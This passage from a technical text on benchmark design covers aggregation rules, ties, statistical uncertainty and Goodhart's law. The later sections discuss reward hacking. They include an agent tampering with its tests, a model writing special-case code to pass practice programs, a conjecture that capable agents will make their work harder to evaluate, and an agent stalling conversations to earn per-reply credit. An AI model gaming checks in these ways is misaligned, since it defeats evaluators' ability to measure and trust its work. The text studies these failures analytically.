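Zhang and Hardt tested how much these problems matter on existing benchmarks. They scored diversity from 0, where all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, where the rankings agree no more than random ones would. They then searched for the irrelevant change that altered the final ranking most.

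For seven benchmarks that average scores, the change was to replace some of the answer key with random answers. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without, on average, changing their order, so it amounts to lowering the task's weight. For eleven benchmarks that use mean win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added whichever weaker models upset their order the most. Three of the score-averaging benchmarks show the range:

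| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (early version) | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the largest move. For those that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt conclude that designers have to trade diversity against stability.

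One direction of this result follows from logic alone, because neither new weights nor added models can change an order that is the same on every task. The sizes of the changes also come from a search for the worst case, in which up to about 99% of a task's answers could be random. When at least half of the answers had to stay correct, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 0.54 to 0.13. More than half of the benchmarks with win rates had a largest move of at least 0.5, or half of the maximum, but seven of the eleven cover only 26 models. The top fifth of 26 models is about five, so half of the maximum move is two places.

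These results describe two ways of combining tasks, and other rules might do better. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theorem is too strict for benchmarks when it requires a rule to work with every possible combination of votes, because real rankings have structure. The paper's main example is single-peaked rankings, where the models can be lined up so that every voter has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of voters, pairwise majority then always gives a consistent order and meets Arrow's other conditions.

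In the three-agent example, the tasks' rankings are single-peaked on the line A-C-B. Task 1's favorite is in the middle, and the favorites of tasks 2 and 3 are at opposite ends. The rankings remain single-peaked on the line D-A-C-B after D joins, and majority voting ranks the four agents C, A, B, D. The tie between A and C therefore came from the Borda rule, since the tasks' preferences are compatible enough to support a stable order.

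Gordienko and colleagues looked for this structure in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters, so they tested combining metrics within a subject rather than combining tasks. They tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 40.9% of them, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The figure was 99.0% when all the metrics measured accuracy, and 33.1% when at least one measured efficiency.

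The 99.0% is unsurprising, because the four accuracy metrics differ mainly in how much stray text they allow around an answer. Metrics that nearly agree are unlikely to produce a cycle, even without the theorem's guarantee. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 40% of the rankings within subjects were single-peaked, though majority voting still gave a consistent order in 81% of cases. Three random rankings would also often avoid a cycle, especially with few models. Across all the metric combinations, majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

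The condition was much rarer on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, where only four of 80 datasets met it or one of two similar conditions. Majority voting still ranked the models consistently on 40 datasets, and on another 21 a single model beat all the others. For the remaining 19, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group, which gave a shortlist on 18. An evaluator can run the same checks with tasks as voters, and it makes more sense to look for a cycle in the actual results than to reject majority voting because one is possible.

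### When users want different things

A consistent order can still serve many users badly. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine six models, a to f, and two populations. In one, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, tastes are more mixed and everyone's favorite is a, b or c. The pairwise results are the same in both populations, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f each time.

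If users try the top three models, everyone in the mixed population finds a favorite, but 40% of users in the divided population find only the three models they like least. More votes of the same kind would not reveal this problem, because the totals for each pair don't show which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues therefore want the top of a leaderboard to represent every large group. They call the top k models locally stable if no model outside them is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of the users. In the divided population, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c, so those three are not locally stable. Replacing c with f makes the top three stable, because every user's first choice is then among them.

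The algorithm works in rounds, picking a few models that suit many users, setting those users aside and picking more models for the rest. It has to ask each user for several comparisons, roughly in proportion to k, the number of models in the list. The proven guarantee is weak. It says that at most a little over 16/k of users prefer a model outside the list, which rules out nothing when the list has 16 models or fewer.

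Haghtalab and colleagues tried the algorithm in a simulation, ranking 20 models with an artificial population built from LMArena votes, whose tastes varied with the type of prompt. When users within each type had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry order failed the test for the top four and the top five, while two versions of the new method passed for top lists of every length. The population had to be artificial because the algorithm chooses its own questions, and nobody yet knows how real visitors would answer them.

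The result is still one list, but a model may be in third place because a large minority strongly favors it, even if most users prefer the model in sixth place. This helps someone who will try several models but misleads someone who reads the list as an order of quality. The method also leaves small groups unprotected. In the three-agent example, a top two of C and A is locally stable even though neither agent is useful for task 3. This is because one task in three is less than the half that the condition requires.

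### Votes ignore the size of a win

Methods that use only rankings discard the size of the differences between scores. Raising A's score on task 3 from 0.10 to 0.16 would make A the Condorcet winner. Raising it further, from 0.16 to 0.59, would not change the rankings, although A would go from nearly useless on that task to about as good as B. Developers who want to climb such a ranking therefore have a reason to seek small gains on tasks where they are just behind a rival and to neglect tasks where the next rival is far ahead.

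Small differences in score are the most likely to be due to chance. A lead of 0.01 barely changes a mean, but a vote counts it as a full win unless the rule treats close scores as ties. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the scores that voting discards may contain useful information.

Losing the sizes is easiest to accept when they have no shared meaning, as with instruction counts and construction costs, and hard to justify when every score is a chance of success. If the scores in the example were success rates, a company with equal numbers of all three jobs would complete 65% of them with A and 60% with C, but C would still win a majority vote.

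## Ties, near-ties and tie-breaking rules

In the three-agent example, ranking by the mean produces an exact tie for second place, because B and C have the same calculated mean, 0.60. Rounding can also make unequal scores look tied. On OWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3% when only the best of eight runs per task counts, and a table in whole percentages would show 58% for both. An extra decimal place separates them, but it does not help with a near-tie, where the difference is smaller than the measurement error and a new set of tasks or runs could easily reverse it.

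Exact ties are common when there are few tasks and each is pass/fail. An agent that attempts ten tasks once can get only eleven different totals, so at least two of fourteen agents must tie. Two agents that each have a 50% chance of passing every task tie 18% of the time with ten tasks, 11% with 26 and 6% with 100. If the three-agent example had a pass mark of 0.5, B would pass all three tasks and come first. A and C would tie with two passes each, which hides A's lead of 0.25 on task 2.

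Caps on scores also create exact ties. Cole and colleagues tested whether choosing an agent's best attempt by its score on the provided cases improves the score on the hidden ones. On a task about faults in machine bearings, every submission got full marks on the provided cases, so all attempts tied. They average the hidden scores of tied attempts, which gives the expected score of a random choice, so the measured benefit on this task was zero. A rule such as "take the latest attempt" might have shown a gain or loss unrelated to the scores on the provided cases.

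### A tie-break is a second objective

Different tie-breaks put different agents in second place:

| Tie-break | B | C | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks won against the other | 1 | 2 | C |
| Best task | 0.60 | 1.00 | C |
| Worst task | 0.60 | 0.15 | B |
| Tasks won against everyone | 1 | 1 | Still tied |

Each tie-breaking rule adds a second objective that applies only when two agents are equal on the first. A rule based on speed could favor either agent, since the scores don't measure speed.

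The International Collegiate Programming Contest ranks teams by problems solved and breaks ties by penalty time. Penalty time is the sum of the minutes a team took to solve each problem, plus 20 minutes for each rejected attempt at a problem it later solved. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, normally breaks ties in favor of the team that submitted first. Other rankings let tied competitors share a place or draw lots. Some have no stated rule, so the order of tied competitors depends on how the software sorts the table, which may be alphabetical.

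Breaking ties by penalty time rewards a skill that the contest is meant to test, and it discourages guessing. Submission time is a weaker sign of quality, and on a leaderboard of AI models it would favor whichever developer released first. Sharing places or drawing lots gives nobody anything extra to aim for, but sharing places doesn't produce a single winner, and drawing lots picks one arbitrarily.

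Tie-breaks matter more as a benchmark gets easier. If five agents solve every task, a tie-break on speed decides their entire ranking, so developers have good reason to tune for speed even if the evaluator considered it minor. But an agent that solves one more task than another ranks higher however slow it is. An evaluator who wants speed to matter even when agents aren't tied should include it in the score.

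### Draws in rating models

The Bradley–Terry model for pairwise comparisons does not allow ties, because its probabilities of a win and a loss add up to 1. A common workaround, also used in chess, is to count a tie as half a win for each agent. This treats ten ties the same as five wins and five losses, although ten ties suggest that the agents are very similar, while the mixed results could come from agents that are good at different tasks.

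Two older extensions give draws a probability of their own. In Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, an agent wins only if it outperforms its opponent by more than a threshold, and anything closer is a draw. In Davidson's, from 1970, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for agent i against agent j are in the proportions

πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ),

where π is an agent's strength and ν sets how common draws are. If i is twice as strong as j and ν is 1, the proportions are 2 : 1 : 1.41, so i wins 45% of matches, loses 23% and draws 32%. With draws as half-wins, i gets 61% of the points. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those points would put i's strength at about 1.6 times j's instead of twice.

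The shortcut therefore makes agents look more evenly matched than they are in decisive matches, but it doesn't necessarily change their order. If all pairs meet equally often, Davidson's model ranks agents in the same order as their points. Discarding draws can be much worse, because an agent with one win and 99 draws against a rival would look unbeatable.

### How uncertain a lead is

To find out how much a lead could be due to chance, an evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task. If the differences have a standard deviation s over n tasks, the standard error of the mean difference is

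s / √n,

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. With very few tasks the multiplier has to be larger. In the three-agent example, B minus C is −0.40, −0.05 and 0.45, with a mean of 0 and a standard error of 0.25. For three tasks the multiplier is 4.3, so the interval runs from about −1.06 to 1.06, which is wider than the range of possible differences. If the three tasks are a sample of the work that matters, the exact tie is no evidence at all that B and C are equally good.

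Subtracting task by task helps because agents tend to find the same tasks hard. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the variance of the difference as

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the more the two agents' scores rise and fall together, the smaller the error. In 40 comparisons between open models, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

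OWE-Bench results show why overlapping intervals are a poor test for ties. Claude Fable 5.2's interval, 46.2 to 63.0, overlaps Astra's, 36.5 to 51.9. Treating the two scores as independent gives Fable's 10.4-point lead an interval of about −1 to 22, which includes zero. Cole and colleagues compared the two models task by task and got an interval of 3.7 to 17.1, which excludes zero.

A task-by-task comparison would probably not separate the models in second to fourth place, Astra, Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol. The intervals for Fable and Astra imply a correlation of about 0.66 between their task scores. If the correlation between Astra and Sol were the same, the interval for Astra's 3-point lead over Sol would be about −3 to 9. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were above 0.92. A correlation that high would be unusual, but it is possible because the two models have similar strengths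 in most of the benchmark's four fields.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the error. If σ_task is the spread of the true differences across tasks, σ_run the noise in a difference from one run per agent, and m the number of runs, the standard error is

√((σ_task² + σ_run²/m) / n).

Suppose there are 26 tasks, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks and 20 points across runs of the same task. One run per task gives a standard error of 5.5 points, eight runs give 4.2, and unlimited runs would give 3.9. Doubling the number of tasks, with eight runs each, would reduce it to 2.9. Treating the original 208 runs as independent would give 2.0, less than half the correct 4.2. On OWE-Bench, scores vary far more across tasks than across runs, and resampling the runs as well as the tasks changed the confidence intervals by at most 0.3 points.

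Tasks can also come in clusters, such as questions on the same subject. The number of questions needed then grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × ICC,

where k is the average size of a cluster and ICC measures how similar the differences are within one. Kotawala applied this to the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth model led the fifth by 6.6 points, largely because of a few subjects. The ICC was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject the factor was 31.5. For this comparison, the whole test contained about as much information as 382 independent questions.

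Kotawala calls a lead resolved if a test of that size would detect such a lead 80% of the time, which requires 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Four of the nine pairs of neighbors on MMLU-Pro were unresolved, and six were after the correction for subjects. The standard is stricter than an ordinary significance test, which the fourth model's unresolved lead of about 2.6 standard errors would pass. An unresolved lead doesn't establish that two agents are practically equal. To show that, an evaluator has to choose the largest difference that doesn't matter and show that the whole interval lies within it.

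### Near-ties when the questions change

The choice of questions can matter even on a test with thousands of them. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) studied open models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, on five question-answering benchmarks. Some questions favor one family more than its models' general ability would predict. Examiners look for the same effect between groups of students and call it differential item functioning (DIF).

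Zheng and Yang split the models into two halves, keeping each uploader's models together. They used one half to select the 50% of questions with the least differential item functioning (DIF), weighted to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. They then rescored the models in the other half on those questions, and repeated the process with the halves swapped. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random sets of questions with the same length and mix. They counted two models as a near-tie if they came from different families and scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark.

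| Benchmark | Questions | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by low-DIF questions | Reversed by random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 5,761 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the low-DIF questions reversed far more near-ties than random questions did. On MMLU-Pro, they reversed 47.1% of near-ties, close to the 50% expected by chance. WinoGrande showed no such difference, but random questions reversed a third of its near-ties, probably because the test is so short that one percentage point is only about 13 questions.

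The overall rankings barely changed. Their Kendall's τ correlation with the original rankings was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families changed order.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. With a different statistical model of ability, the excess fell from 24.4 points to 9.2 on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH. Near-ties within a single family also reversed about 10 points more often than with random questions, so questions that favor one family over another explain only part of the effect. No family gained consistently, and Zheng and Yang don't claim that the low-DIF questions make a better test. They didn't test agents, but agent benchmarks usually have far fewer tasks, so their near-ties are probably at least as fragile.

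### Ranges of ranks and the need for a winner

A leaderboard can publish a range of ranks for each agent. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, test every pair of models for a significant difference. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The tests need a correction for multiple comparisons, because 14 equally good agents form 91 pairs, and uncorrected tests at the 5% level would show a false difference in four or five of those pairs on average.

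The width of the range depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 results per model as separate observations, they could clearly distinguish the models. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranges widened and any of three models could have been fourth. Treating the prompts as the sample gave narrow ranges again. The narrow ranges describe performance on these particular subjects, while most readers want to know how the models would do on others.

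The method used to calculate rank ranges also matters, especially when agents are truly equal. If three agents tie for second place, each one's true rank is the whole range from second to fourth. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated such cases in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*. Ranges from pairwise tests contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for ranges from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the results and ranks the agents again.

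Some leaderboards, such as LMArena's, have used a simpler rule that ranks one model below another only if their separate intervals don't overlap. On OWE-Bench, this rule would put five models, including Astra, in joint first place, although the task-by-task comparison shows that Fable is better than Astra.

Awarding a prize or buying an agent means picking one, even when the scores nearly tie. A buyer can do so without statistical certainty. If two agents cost the same, the one with the higher mean score is the better choice, even if its lead could be luck. If one is much cheaper, a near-tie is a good reason to choose it.

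A rule that breaks near-ties by cost can fail to produce a winner when agents are compared in pairs. Suppose a buyer treats OWE-Bench scores within 4 points as tied and then prefers the lower cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beats Sol on cost, Sol beats Astra on cost, and Astra beats Sonnet because it scores 5.2 points higher. The buyer can avoid this cycle by listing the agents within 4 points of the best score among the candidates and choosing the cheapest.

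Organizers awarding a prize have less room for judgment, so they have to publish the tie-breaking rule in advance. They could instead hold a playoff on new tasks, but splitting the prize would usually cost less. With the correlation assumed above, a playoff would need about 220 tasks like OWE-Bench's to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point lead.

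## Why a score comes apart from its goal when it is optimized

The economist Charles Goodhart is best known for warning, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was discussing central banks that try to steer the economy by targeting the money supply. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he has called it a throwaway remark. His claim was the fairly narrow one that two quantities may move together while people only observe them, and stop once a government uses one to control the other.

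*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart and independently of him. Campbell claimed that the more a public statistic matters for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it corrupts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school program in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, which made the scores useless as evidence and distorted the teaching.

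The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is broader than either. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits it to Marilyn Strathern. This version doesn't explain how the measure fails, and an evaluator has to know that to choose a remedy.

### Four ways for a score to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which optimizing a score can make it diverge from its goal. They concede that their categories don't match the original claims, which nobody had stated formally.

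In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. An agent can rank first because its few runs happened to go well. This can happen even if nobody reacts to the score, so it is quite different from what Goodhart meant.

The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary results fails for extreme ones. A scientific program's runtime normally depends mostly on its calculations. But in the quantum-circuit program from Accelerate Bench, a large speed-up came from loading some libraries later. Runtime had always included overhead, so it was a good measure of calculation only while the overhead was comparatively small. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish such oversimplified models from cases where the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

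The causal variant occurs when optimization targets something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by its predicted ratings then produces longer answers that are no better. Rewarding agents for making few tool calls carries the same risk, because a skilled agent may make few calls, but the last-placed model on FinTrace also made few.

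In the adversarial variant, a party with a different aim influences the score, such as an agent that tampers with its tests or a developer who enters weakened copies of a model to win a Borda count. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the evaluator's own incentive creates the conflict. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Training an agent on its score creates such an incentive. According to the 2022 scaling study, its models were too weak for adversarial behavior to be expected, and its results might not hold for stronger ones.

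The same symptom can have several causes. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore treat the four variants as candidate explanations that each need evidence of the mechanism. For example, the gap between practice and hidden scores in the MicroPython task could arise because an agent tried many versions and kept the one with the luckiest practice result, or because it wrote special code for the practice programs. More practice programs would help in the first case. The shortcuts in GPT-6.1 Sol's code showed that its gap had the second cause.

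### How much of a lead is real

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that an agent's score S is its true quality Q plus noise N, that Q and N are independent and normally distributed, and that the noise averages zero. Noise here means everything in the score other than quality, including luck in the choice of tasks. With normal distributions, the best prediction of Q from S is a straight line with slope Cov(Q, S) / Var(S). Because the noise is independent of quality,

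Cov(Q, S) = Cov(Q, Q + N) = Var(Q) and Var(S) = Var(Q) + Var(N).

If μ is the average quality of all agents, the expected quality of an agent with score S is therefore

μ + k(S − μ), where k = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N)).

When the two variances are equal, k is one half, and an agent that scores 20 points above average is probably only 10 points better than average. If we subtract one agent's formula from another's, μ cancels, so one agent's expected true lead over another is k times its observed lead.

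The amount of shrinkage depends on which agents you compare. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of 15 points across a leaderboard, k is 225/241, or 0.93, and the observed leads are nearly right. Among a few leading models chosen in advance, the standard deviation of true quality might be only 3 points. Then k is 9/25, or 0.36, and a 3-point lead shrinks to about 1 point.

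Shrinking every score toward the average by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but agents with different amounts of testing need different factors. Suppose the average is 50. Agent X scored 70 in a few runs, with k = 0.5, and agent Y scored 65 in many, with k = 0.9. Their expected qualities are 60 and 63.5, so Y is the better choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because this kind of Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the correction improves the estimate but doesn't remove the noise. The noise also matters more when a developer reports the best of many versions of an agent.

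With normal noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so stricter selection never lowers expected quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) instead studies the same model with power-law errors, which make extreme values much more common. If the errors have a thicker tail than quality does, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores.

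Suppose 100 programs run between 2 and 10 times faster than the original, but a timing bug makes one of them, at random, appear 500 times faster. The program ranked first is probably mediocre, while those ranked second to fifth are among the best. Capping scores limits how much such an error can add to an average, but the faulty result may still rank first.

### What happens to the qualities a score leaves out

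Even without measurement noise, an agent has a reason to sacrifice any quality that the score leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which the score counts only some of the attributes a person values. More of any attribute is better, but it also uses up a limited resource.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The person values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being and no attribute can fall below zero, optimization could go like this:

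| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value climbs to 20 and then falls below its starting point. As the score gains its last 0.14 points, the true value falls by 1.86 points.

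Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could raise the score by lowering that attribute a little and spending the freed resource on a scored one. They also prove that optimizing any incomplete score eventually pushes true value below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can get bad enough to bring true value below that level. The second condition fails in the table, where the attributes stop at zero, and for many benchmark tasks. An agent scored only on speed may write unreadable code, but it can do only limited harm inside a sealed test environment.

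Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a score can't be gamed. They call a score and a goal hackable if the two rank at least one pair of behaviors in opposite orders. Suppose the goal is for a robot to clean as many of three equally valuable rooms as possible. If the score counts only two of the rooms, the score and goal are unhackable, because no set of cleaned rooms can be better than another on the score and worse on the goal. If the score counts only one room, cleaning that room beats cleaning the other two on the score (1 to 0) but loses on the goal (1 to 2).

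Counting all three rooms equally can also reverse the true order. This doesn't happen if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if they are 1, 1.5 and 3, the count ranks the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above the third alone, worth 3. A benchmark that counts solved tasks equally has the same problem when one task is worth more than several others together.

These examples allow only a few fixed behaviors. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can also vary the probabilities of its actions freely, a score and a goal can be unhackable only if they rank all behaviors identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so the score and the goal are like two tilted planes over the space of behaviors. Unless the planes tilt in exactly the same direction, some small change in behavior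 moves up one and down the other.

If the list of behaviors is finite, there may be no such step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in this case, any goal has a score that differs from it without reversing any pair, provided at least two of the behaviors really differ. We can find such a score by gradually tilting the goal's plane until two behaviors are about to change places. At that point they tie, so the tilted plane doesn't distinguish them, but it reverses no pair.

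The first result is closer to the situation of language-model agents, which choose actions with adjustable probabilities. But it is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on a definition that Skalse and colleagues call "arguably too strict". Under that definition, a score counts as hackable even if its only flaw is that it rates some excellent behavior low, and training would never find that behavior. A hackable score also does not necessarily lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard. It starts from a score that correlates with the goal under some ordinary way of behaving, and calls the score hackable if the behavior that maximizes it does worse on the goal than the ordinary behavior.

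### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply an older result from economics to AI agents. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang assume that work has several qualities, that the evaluation misses at least one, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited effort with diminishing returns. The agent then acts as if each quality had this weight:

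- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

Here w is how much the evaluator values the quality, r is the quality's weight in the score, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent follows the score instead of the real goal.

They prove that an unmeasured quality never gets more effort than it would under the best allocation. If the agent's allocation and the best one both give every quality some effort, the unmeasured quality gets strictly less, and the work as a whole is worse. The proof compares the weights the agent acts on with the true weights w. Every quality keeps a share (1 − λ) of its true weight, and only the measured ones get something added. An agent that equalizes the return on its last unit of effort across all qualities therefore moves effort away from the unmeasured ones.

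That part is a theorem, given the assumptions, but some of the conclusions Wang and Huang draw from it are less secure. They claim that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its weight in the score exceeds its true weight. This can fail if another quality is even more overweighted. For example, suppose three qualities each have a true weight of 1 and grow with the square root of effort, and λ = 0.5. If the score weights the first at 1.2 and the second at 5, and ignores the third, the first gets 12% of the effort, far below the ideal of a third.

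Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion grows without bound as an agent gains tools. They assume that some fixed share of the pairs of tools adds a quality of its own, such as whether the agent passes results correctly from one tool to the next. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. It follows from their assumptions that if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the measured share of qualities falls toward zero. But they haven't proved that distortion increases as the measured share falls.

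In their model, a single overall score would cause no distortion if it gave every quality its true weight, although they dismiss the idea that one score could cover everything, arguing that one number carries too little information. Whether a score covers a quality depends on whether the score changes when the quality does. For example, many errors in an agent's chain of tool calls change the result of a check on the airline's final database, even though the check doesn't list those errors.

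Two further claims are explicitly conjectures. The first is that agents above some level of capability will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate. The second is that, within some range above that level, a more capable agent may leave the evaluator worse off.

### How the form of an aggregate directs effort

Peng and colleagues tried other scoring formulas on DMAIC-Bench, and most of them barely changed the ranking. But they were rescoring existing runs, and the runs themselves change if developers optimize their agents for a formula.

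Suppose a developer has ten hours to improve an agent that starts at 0 on two components. An hour of work adds 0.10 to component 1 or 0.05 to component 2. The best plan depends on how the evaluator combines them:

| Rule | Hours on 1 | Hours on 2 | Component 1 | Component 2 | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
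| Minimum | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Maximizing a weighted sum puts every hour into the component with the largest product of weight and gain per hour. With equal weights, that is component 1. Raising component 2's weight changes nothing until it passes two-thirds, and then all ten hours move to component 2. No choice of weights makes a balanced plan better than an extreme one. Diminishing returns make the allocation less extreme. If the components grew with the square root of the hours, reaching 1.00 and 0.50 after ten, maximizing the mean would put eight hours into component 1 and two into component 2.

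Under the geometric mean, the developer spends five hours on each component, because at that point one more hour would raise either one by a fifth. Under the minimum, the developer spends most of the time on the component that is harder to improve. Under a gate, the developer works on whatever is below the pass mark, because improvement above it is not rewarded.

Spreading effort is worse when the components can substitute for each other, because the plan that maximizes the mean delivers a total of 1.00 and the plan that maximizes the minimum delivers only 0.67. If a verifier can be fooled, an agent scored by the mean can fake a component and raise the aggregate by up to that component's full weight. Under a minimum, faking one component gains nothing while another is lower, but a verifier that wrongly rejects good work can hold down the whole score. No rule directs effort to a quality that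 isn't among its components.

### Why more components can help or hurt

Adding the omitted quality to the score can fix this if the new component measures that quality accurately. In the recommendation example, a score that counted all four attributes equally would be highest when each attribute is 5, which is also when the true value is highest. But qualities that are easy to forget are often hard to measure, so the new component may reward something else.

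An AI judge that rates an agent's explanations may come to reward fluent writing. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures this with the false-pass rate, which is how often a judge passes work that failed. To reduce it, the paper derives the judge's rubric from runs with known outcomes. Adding components to a score also adds places for a flaw. If each component has an independent 5% chance of being exploitable, a ten-component score has about a 40% chance of containing at least one that can be exploited.

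Credit for intermediate steps is especially risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a case where reaching the real goal earns a large reward but is followed by a long period with little reward. If the score also includes even a small reward for an intermediate goal, the best policy is to stay at the intermediate goal and never reach the real one. Similarly, suppose a customer-service agent earns 1 point for solving a problem, which ends the conversation, and 0.05 for every helpful reply. Solving the problem after four replies earns 1.20, while 40 replies without a solution earn 2.00. The designer could cap the total credit for replies at 0.20, or give it only if the agent solves the problem.

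### Where the split begins

Scores can still be useful, because score and goal often improve together for a long time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in a wide range of environments where optimizing an imperfect score often reduced true performance, but only beyond a critical point. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment with deliberately imperfect scores in which four of nine settings did not lead to reward hacking. They also wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, although agents were much weaker then.

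In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the critical point is where further gains in the score stop being worth what is given up for them. At the start of the recommendation example, giving up a small amount of diversity frees enough of the resource for seven times as much revenue. The exchange gets worse as revenue rises, reaching one for one at the midpoint. Beyond that, each gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity lost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small enough improvement in the score is also a true improvement if the score contains the attributes with the highest value per unit of resource and the agent wastes nothing. An evaluator can therefore revise the score whenever the exchange stops being worthwhile, provided the agent doesn't change things faster than the evaluator can respond. For a benchmark, that means replacing tasks and repairing verifiers between versions,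 which makes scores harder to compare over time.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that an agent that optimizes the repaired score does at least as well on the true goal as a chosen reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but not under the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues.

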